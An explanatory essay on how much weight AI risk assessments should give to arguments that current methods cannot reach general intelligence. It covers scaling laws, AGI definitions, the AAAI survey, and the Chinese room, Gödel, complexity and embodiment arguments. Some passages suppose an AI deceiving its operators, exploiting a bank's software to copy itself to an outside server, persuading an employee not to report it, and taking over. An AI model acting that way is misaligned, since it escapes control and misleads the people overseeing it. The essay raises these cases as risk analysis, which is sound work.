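# How much weight AI risk assessments should give to arguments that current AI methods cannot reach general intelligence

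## What does it mean to say that current AI cannot become general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one AI system to do most intellectual work at or above human level, including work nobody prepared it for. Several companies are trying to build such a system, and much of the worry about humans losing control of AI concerns what it would do. Some philosophers, linguists and AI researchers think the attempt will fail, at least with current methods. Some hold that silicon chips cannot support thought, others that a mind needs a body, that language models only recombine text, or that trained systems fail when they meet something new. An insufficiency argument is any argument that current methods cannot reach general intelligence, however far anyone scales them. The opposing scaling view is that more computing power, more data and incremental improvements will be enough.

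Whether such an argument should reassure anybody depends on what exactly it denies, and that takes some sorting out.

### What the current methods are

Developers start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, they give it an enormous amount of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The lower the probability it assigned to the actual next word, the higher the penalty, and the average penalty is called the loss. The training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across trillions of words. The result is a large language model. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

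Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, and a person, another model, or an automatic check (such as whether a piece of code runs) scores the attempts. Training then makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers also train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a hard question can get more computation than an easy one. Finally, a surrounding program gives the model tools. When the model writes a request to search the web or run code, the program does it and returns the result.

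Some insufficiency arguments were aimed at pretraining, and an argument against pure text prediction does not necessarily apply to a model that has also learned by trial and error. A model's parameters also normally stay fixed once it is in use, so anything it learns on a job is stored in its input text or in saved notes.

The scaling view leans on an empirical regularity called a scaling law. In its simplest form:

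L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known version in 2020. They found an α of about 0.05 for computing power, provided that developers increase the model size and data together. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, roughly a million-fold increase. However, the computing power behind leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose prose was largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction. At fourfold a year, a million-fold increase takes ten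 years.

People on both sides can read that curve as support for their view. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours systems built from AI agents over a single ever-larger model, treats the shrinking gains as an inevitable bottleneck, while a believer in scaling sees that the gains continue. Neither reading settles much, because L measures how well a network predicts text. Nobody has a formula for predicting from L whether a system could run a laboratory, and Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between loss and general intelligence unclear. The curve also describes only pretraining, so it gives no estimate of what reinforcement learning or tools might add.

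### Three definitions of general intelligence

OpenAI's founding charter defines general AI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition. This definition is useful because it refers to things people can observe, but "most" and "valuable" can both be read strictly or loosely.

Surveys of researchers have often used a higher standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey in which researchers answered questions about machines that can do every or almost every task that humans can do now. Read literally, this includes the tasks involved in plumbing and nursing.

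*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a more precise cognitive profile. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad human abilities drawn from a psychological theory, each counting for 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. It deliberately leaves out physical skills. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

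On-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines, rose from zero to seven points out of ten between the two models. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, stayed at zero. Yet storage accounts for only ten of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Speed accounts for another seven, and hardly anybody argues that slowness is a barrier in principle. A model with full marks everywhere else and zero for storage would score 90%, but it might not be able to hold down a job. A person who formed no new memories but kept excellent notes might manage in some professions and be useless in others, so a high score under the cognitive definition does not guarantee that a model meets the economic one.

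Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but on the full automation of labour only by 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which explains some of the 69-year gap but probably not all of it. The same survey found that wording alone shifts answers considerably.

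On a loose enough definition, current AI is already general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test.

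Others who have worked on AGI for decades disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet, and Ben Goertzel said that Astra lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how a system learns, and Goertzel's is about whether it produces original ideas. Both could apply to a system that does most paid work.

Under a strict definition, AI still lacks two major abilities. The first is physical work. Nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, according to a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The second is learning on the job, which is the zero in the memory column. So even when people agree on all the facts, whether "current AI cannot become general" is true, false or undecided may depend on how they define "general".

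### Impossible, in need of a new method, or far off

Even with the definition fixed, people confuse three claims. The first is that no digital computer can have general intelligence. The second is that current methods cannot produce it, so a new method is needed. The third is that it is far off.

The claim of impossibility mostly implies the other claims. If no digital computer can be generally intelligent, then current methods cannot produce general intelligence, since they run on digital computers, and it will never arrive unless somebody builds it on different hardware. The other claims do not imply impossibility.

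If no amount of scaling ever raises the zero for memory storage, because a network with fixed parameters cannot do that sort of learning, then general intelligence needs a new method. It could still be possible, since a digital computer might be able to run that method, and it might not be far off if a laboratory found the method next spring. If scaling does raise the score, but only after the million-fold increase in computing power worked out above, then current methods suffice. General intelligence would still be a long way off if growth in computing power slowed to one doubling a year, because the increase would take twenty years.

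The four families of argument support different claims:

| Argument | Central premise | What follows if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Material (substrate-dependence) | Intelligence or understanding depends on a physical process that digital computers lack | Impossible on digital computers; other hardware remains open |
| Body (embodiment) | General intelligence requires learning through a body that acts in the physical world | Systems without bodies are not enough |
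| Meaning (the "stochastic parrot") | A language model stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning | Training on text alone is not enough |
| Novelty (distribution shift) | Trained systems fail when situations differ from those in their training | Current methods are not enough, provided that the failure survives scaling |

"Stochastic parrot" is the linguist Emily Bender's phrase. "Distribution shift" is the technical term for a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used.

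The right-hand column contains no dates. To conclude from any of these arguments that general AI is far off, a sceptic needs a further premise about how long the missing piece will take to find. The body argument comes closest to supplying one, since robots gather experience at the speed of the physical world. But it does not show that general AI is impossible, and its advocates do not claim that it does. The chapter on embodiment in the AAAI report says that a body coupled to an environment is essential to real intelligence in agents that act in the world, but it also reports seeing no intrinsic obstacle to building such agents at human level.

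The material argument has a different weakness as a guide to risk. It is often about understanding or consciousness, while all three definitions above concern performance. A machine that did a chemist's work without understanding it could do as much damage as one that understood.

### What the AAAI survey measured

Sceptics often cite one number: about three quarters of AI researchers doubt that scaling will produce AGI. It comes from a community survey that accompanied the AAAI report. The item concerned "scaling up current AI approaches", and 76% of respondents called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

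That result is about the need for a new method, not about impossibility, and it contains no date. Press reports blurred it in other ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models and applied the 76% to all 475 people in the survey. Fortune (2025) set the figure beside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. LeCun's claim is narrower, because someone could agree with him and still expect success from language models combined with other existing techniques.

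The sample leaned towards academia and North America. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students; 53% were in North America. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodiment, and the AAAI report warns in its embodiment chapter that this self-selection may bias the results. If the AGI theme drew a share somewhere in that range, the 76% rests on between about 150 and 260 people. Random error at that size would be only five to seven percentage points either way. Self-selection is the larger worry, and it affects larger surveys too. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses to their survey of researchers' worries about AI, but they had written to 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%.

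It is less clear what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as developers were starting to use reinforcement learning to train models in long written reasoning. The AAAI report treats such models as ongoing research. Some respondents might have counted them as a current approach, and others as the new idea that the field needed. Many may have thought that current approaches lacked symbolic techniques, meaning programs that manipulate explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% believed that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

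"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of success could reasonably choose that answer, and 30% is a high probability when assessing a possible catastrophe. The survey is decent evidence that many academic researchers doubted the scaling view in early 2025, but it doesn't measure how strongly they doubted it.

### Where a timeline enters a risk assessment

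A risk assessment is an attempt to work out what could go wrong over a given period, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do. Long-term risk, in this debate, is harm that would come from generally intelligent systems, above all loss of human control. The name implies nothing about the date. For that kind of harm the likelihood splits into two factors:

P(harm by year T) = P(AGI by year T) × P(harm by year T, given AGI by year T)

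The first factor comes from a timeline, which is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a disaster in that period, if AGI does arrive, at 5%. Multiplying the two gives a 2% risk of disaster. If an insufficiency argument persuades her to cut the 40% to 20%, the risk halves to 1%. It would fall to zero only if she were certain that the argument is sound and that no new method will turn up within the ten years.

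The second factor may also change for the worse. If general intelligence comes from an unfamiliar method, safety techniques researchers developed on language models may not work on it.

It also matters which event a timeline dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a capability's first appearance, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. An economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 and an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 may therefore both be right. An assessment of the risk of losing control of AI needs the engineer's date, because a system could do harm before anyone sells it.

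Near-term risk, meaning harm from systems that exist now or that need no general intelligence, does not depend on this calculation. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software, for example, is a problem for the bank whether or not it counts as general. Sarma and colleagues name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as areas where a system well short of AGI could be dangerous, and several leading developers tie their precautions to specific abilities of that kind.

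## Could any digital computer be generally intelligent?

A sound argument that no digital computer could be generally intelligent would be the most reassuring insufficiency argument, because AGI would then require different hardware. Some arguments of this kind concern what a machine could do, while others concern only whether it could understand or feel anything.

### The Chinese room and biological naturalism

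The philosopher John Searle published the best-known of these arguments in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shape in the rule book to find which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

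The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and room. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese. Philosophers still disagree, but a risk assessor does not need to settle the question, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If he is right, a program could talk an employee into giving away a password without understanding the conversation.

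Searle called his position biological naturalism. On this view, consciousness is a biological process like digestion, and simulating it doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest food. Most opponents of this view are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on how a system's parts work together, whatever they are made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a current version of the view. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) asks whether AI could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious", which treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he argues that consciousness probably has more to do with being alive than with computing. But according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he is open to conscious AI of an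 unfamiliar kind that is "in some relevant sense alive".

Even if consciousness is not computable, that would not limit what a machine can do. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* explains that an artificial system could still reproduce complex behaviour, and even have a detailed model of itself, without experiencing anything. Whether the system has experiences makes very little difference to whether people can control it, though it matters a great deal for how they ought to treat it.

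A lack of consciousness could limit a machine's abilities if some skill, such as sensing when a negotiating partner is about to walk out, required actual feeling. But anyone could discover that limit by testing the machine, without first settling what consciousness is. If the machine passed, that would be evidence that the skill does not require feeling.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books from 1989 and 1994, made an argument that is about ability. It relies on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could list everything that follows from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence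 of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G".

If F proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic. But G is the statement that F does not prove G, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas and Penrose differ in the details, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a computer program can prove everything that a human mathematician can prove, and nothing else. Its results make up a formal system F.
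2. F is consistent, because the mathematician reasons consistently.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true, by the reasoning above.
5. So she can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

If this works, no computer can have the full mathematical ability of a human being. It would not follow that the mind is supernatural. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows human thinking to be computation in some sense, just not the sort that a Turing machine can do. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer.)

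The trouble is in steps 2 and 4. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of her own mathematical reasoning, and nobody knows that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. Even Gottlob Frege, one of the most careful logicians of the nineteenth century, chose axioms as a foundation for arithmetic that contradicted each other, as Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in 1902. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who worried that claims of this kind assume human infallibility.

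Mathematicians may be consistent when they take enough care, as a defender could reply, but the mathematician would still have to establish that a particular program is consistent, possibly an enormous one that she has never seen. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that the argument shows at most that if we are machines, we cannot find out which machines we are.

In 1962, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a human parallel, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, but everybody else can see that it is true. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that Lucas is less intelligent than other people.

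The restriction is also very narrow. It applies only to consistent systems, and a language model that sometimes gets its sums wrong is not one. A machine that never made a mistake would be unable to prove a particular sentence about itself, called its Gödel sentence. It could adopt that sentence as a new axiom, but it would then have a new Gödel sentence that it could not prove. It is hard to think of any task, useful or harmful, that requires a machine to prove its own Gödel sentence.

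### Complex systems and a losing gamble

More recently, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the thesis of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith believe the mind is entirely physical, but argue, without relying on logic puzzles, that nobody can write down or train an adequate model of it.

They argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. They use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour these systems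 generate, and that faster chips would not help because the necessary model would still be missing.

The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average for one individual over a long time equals the average across many individuals at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across all players grows by 5% a round:

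½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how any particular player was likely to fare.

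Landgrebe and Smith see a related problem in machine learning. A model's error rate on a sample of data reliably predicts its future errors only if the future data come from the same distribution as the sample. They argue that because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, the situations in which a model is used will always differ from those in its training data, so no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

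However, the gamble can be simulated in a few lines of code, and a learning program trained on enough rounds would infer both multipliers and the odds. It would also correctly predict that most players will end up poor. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on irregularity, and they would need to show that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns for a model to use. Language clearly has many, and they accept that language models have captured mostly correct syntax.

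They also treat the lack of a guarantee as proof of impossibility. When the data change, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and performance may get slightly or much worse. A doctor who trained in Oslo has no guarantee of doing well in Lagos, but she may still do well. How much AI systems degrade on unfamiliar problems has to be measured, because the theory of ergodic processes does not give the answer.

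### If physics is computable, is the brain?

One objection to any argument of this sort comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Since the brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that a universal computer could simulate a brain, with all its abilities.

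Deutsch's universal computer is a quantum computer. A conventional digital computer can approximate a quantum one to any desired accuracy, but doing so might take impractically long. The principle therefore concerns what is possible in theory, not how much computing it would require.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. This is correct, but anyone who rejects the principle for the brain should explain which physical process in the brain a computer could not simulate.

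Their second answer is better. A simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a human brain, this would mean specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all that. They say explicitly that they are not claiming a complex system would be uncomputable if its dynamics were known. This answer gives good reason not to expect anyone to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it also changes their thesis considerably. In this version, a digital computer could be generally intelligent if it had the right program, but nobody could ever obtain that program.

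Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. But both limits also apply to human beings. An exact simulation of a competent chemist, connected to suitable inputs and outputs, would be as competent at chemistry as the original.

### Matching an ability without copying the brain

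Most AI developers are not trying to copy a brain. Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, builds on this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a reply to the first edition of the book. He distinguishes emulating a system (doing what it does in the same way) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method). For example, two programs can sort a list of names by different procedures and produce the same list. AGI requires only the same results. Since people differ widely in intelligence, a machine would only have to get within the human range, not match any one person.

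Landgrebe and Smith argue that a partial model would not be enough, because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. Their evidence is that neurological disease or intoxication damages thinking even when most of the brain still works. This shows that the brain depends on its parts, but not that other machines need the same ones. A mechanical watch stops when its spring breaks, for example, but a quartz watch keeps time without one.

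Their standard of success is also very high. Rapaport quotes their view that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers fall far short of that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success. Similarly, a system that tries to deceive its operators can pose a risk even if its model of them is imperfect, as long as the model is good enough often enough.

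Rapaport's other main objection is that the book rules out only the *known* types of mathematical model, so somebody could still invent another. He adds that the complex-systems specialists Landgrebe and Smith cite describe such systems as algorithmic. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, even with computers' help. They may be right, but this is an opinion about future mathematics, and their thesis was supposed to establish a mathematical impossibility.

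The argument may also rule out human learning. Someone born in 2000 learned about the world from a limited sample of it, yet at 26 she copes with technologies, institutions and people that the sample did not include. If learning from a sample could never prepare anyone for a non-ergodic world, it could not have prepared her for these.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. But upbringing prepares the brain for about two decades, and evolution prepared it over hundreds of millions of years in environments that kept changing. Even if the brain has some special capacity for coping with novelty, a physical mechanism must provide it, because Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. That mechanism works in a non-ergodic world, so non-ergodicity does not prevent a physical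 system from being intelligent. The argument also requires the premise that no program could do what this mechanism does, which is very close to its conclusion.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material that was absent from training, because they believe machines cannot cope with sequences of words they have not seen. Read literally, this is already false, since almost any long paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and language models answer such paragraphs all the time. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models still have some success, though less, on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail on problems that are new in some deeper way, but this depends on evidence about how machines handle novelty rather than on anything special to digital computers.

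### A theorem about learning to behave like a human

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation, which would mean that a digital computer could think in principle. But they claim to have a formal proof that training a computer on data is not a feasible way to make it think. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

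They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with ideal working conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what humans might do in them. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She is looking for a program A, small enough for her computer's memory, that meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

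Here s is a situation, described by a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in a given situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly. Her method needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

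According to the theorem, even this undemanding task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The result depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures related to P ≠ NP. If the time doubled with every extra bit, for example, a situation that took 300 bits to describe, about as much as a short sentence, would require some 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

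The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to another problem. Somebody supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that finding out which is true is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist; if repeated attempts all failed, one almost certainly would not. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method can exist.

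### What the proof leaves out

The reasoning is valid for a learning method that must handle *any* data a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that can handle human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

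A fast program may generate data that nobody can learn from. For example, a short program that contains a strong cipher's secret key can predict every bit of the cipher's output, but a learner who sees only examples of that output has no practical way to find the program. Nobody expected machine learning to work on all data that fast programs can generate, and van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour resembles the unlearnable cases.

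Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", every step of the proof still goes through, which would make learning to classify ImageNet intractable. But neural networks had learned to do it well by 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling dark images from bright ones, which is trivial. The theorem must therefore represent the claim that a particular task is intractable incorrectly.

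Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Nobody knows whether a similarly suitable design exists for general intelligence, or whether anyone will find it, but the theorem does not rule out such a design.

The proof could perhaps be repaired by arguing that some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a cipher, since people with pen and paper can follow a great many algorithms. Guerzhoy finds this unconvincing. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include what people write down along the way. Without those notes, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting somebody's encrypted messages without the key. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that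 nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, including the companies that talk as if it were.

Human beings are also a problem for this argument. Children acquire human behaviour, and if thinking is computation, as the theorem assumes, they do it by computing. Even if they can do so only because evolution gave them a suitable brain, evolution is also a physical process. Guerzhoy argues that if no feasible physical process could produce human-level language, then either language appeared on Earth through an exponentially unlikely accident or the conjectures behind the theorem are false. It is more plausible that the task is easier than the worst case.

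Existing systems are also difficult to reconcile with the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the AI systems people build in practice fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. Yet language models predict the next word of a human text far better than chance, and this task has the same form as Dr. Ingenia's, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is a small part of human behaviour, and that the failures will appear as situations become more complex. They are right that rigorous tests find differences between models and people. But a system can differ from people and still be capable; chess programs, for example, win without playing like humans.

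### What a machine could still do

The Chinese room argument and biological naturalism are consistent with an AI system finding a flaw in a bank's software, using the flaw to copy itself to an outside server, and then persuading an employee not to report what happened. They imply only that the system would not understand what it was doing, or would feel nothing while doing it.

If the Gödel argument were sound, no computer could match the whole of human mathematical insight, but robbing a bank does not require that. The theorem itself shows only that a consistent system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved, assuming the usual conjectures in complexity theory, that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can generate, but nobody has shown that such a method cannot learn to find software flaws or persuade bank employees.

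Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out the most. If they are right, no machine can perform reliably for long in an open-ended environment, and a campaign of deception against people who notice things and change their plans would probably fail. The first step would still be possible, since they describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) adds that no AI system could "will" a takeover of human society. A machine may well be unable to will something if that means consciously wanting it, but a chess program captures a queen without consciously wanting to, so lacking a will in that sense would not by itself prevent a takeover.

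## Does general intelligence require a body?

Advocates of embodiment usually accept that a machine could have a body. If they are right that general intelligence requires one, no system that only exchanges text with people will ever be generally intelligent, and AGI depends on progress in robotics. But AI might need a body only for physical work, in which case a system without one could still do most research, persuasion and programming.

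### Skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of the 1960s, in which programmers tried to write down the facts and rules behind intelligent behaviour. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he observed that people learning to drive or dance follow rules at first, slowly and awkwardly, until the body takes over. He doubted that the rules had simply become unconscious. A blind man feeling his way with a cane pays attention to the objects it touches, not to its position or the pressure on his palm. Dreyfus believed that recognising patterns was also a bodily skill, and that all intelligent behaviour depended on it. Whether AI was possible therefore depended on whether anyone could build an artificial agent with a body.

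*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) puts more weight on relevance. A program that stores millions of facts has to find the few that matter at the moment. It also has to work out which facts to update when something changes, which is a version of the frame problem. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter in each. But the program would need another description to recognise which situation it was in, and so on without end.

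People don't seem to have this problem. A teacher in a hot classroom opens a window without first considering the chalk dust in the corners. Dreyfus thought that experience gradually changes how a situation looks to her, so that what matters stands out. But what matters to her depends on human needs, size and ways of moving. He concluded that a machine would need a model of "a body very much like ours", and that nobody had a chance of building one.

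Dreyfus was largely right about rules, but modern neural networks do not work by looking up explicit rules either. Training changes how a network responds to its next input, which is fairly close to his account of human learning. Networks also learned to recognise objects in photographs without bodies, so at least some pattern recognition does not require one. One of his examples was a racing expert who can tell that a horse's allergy to goldenrod might decide a race. A language model can make the same connection if somebody mentions the allergy and the goldenrod growing beside the track.

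Dreyfus also underestimated machines with bodies. He argued that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked this claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 ping-pong matches against human players.

### Intelligence from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, agreed with Dreyfus that the body was important, but he wanted to build machines that had one. In the 1980s, most robots planned their movements from an internal description of their surroundings, which went out of date whenever something moved. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors instead. He thought that higher intellect had to be built on perception and movement, so researchers should start with machines like simple animals and work upwards.

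Dreyfus replied that these robots, like ants, responded only to fixed features of their environment. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then moved on to a humanoid robot, Cog. Dreyfus was scornful of the move and said Cog achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that progress had merely been slower than expected, and blamed a lack of graduate students.

Language models are a bigger problem for the bottom-up view, because they acquired advanced abilities without the foundation it treats as necessary. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes that they became proficient with language without any of the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need, though he adds that they still have a strong tendency to make things up. Engineers have evidently not had to follow the order of evolution, which produced walking long before algebra.

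### How much has a four-year-old seen?

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the company AMI, bases his argument on data. He made a well-known calculation in March 2024, which appears in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out the details. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, which LeCun assumes carry 10 bytes a second:

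16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model's training text at the time was about 10¹³ tokens (words or word fragments) of about two bytes each:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

The child has therefore taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model, even though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the text. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

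By July 2026, LeCun's own comparison no longer gave the child a 50-fold advantage. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts both the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes. His estimate for text had grown fivefold. His estimate for the child had shrunk tenfold, which is what one gets by assuming one byte a second per optic nerve fibre. Other estimates put the flow through the optic nerves at 1 to 10 megabits a second, or between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes over 16,000 hours, which is less than LeCun's new figure for text.

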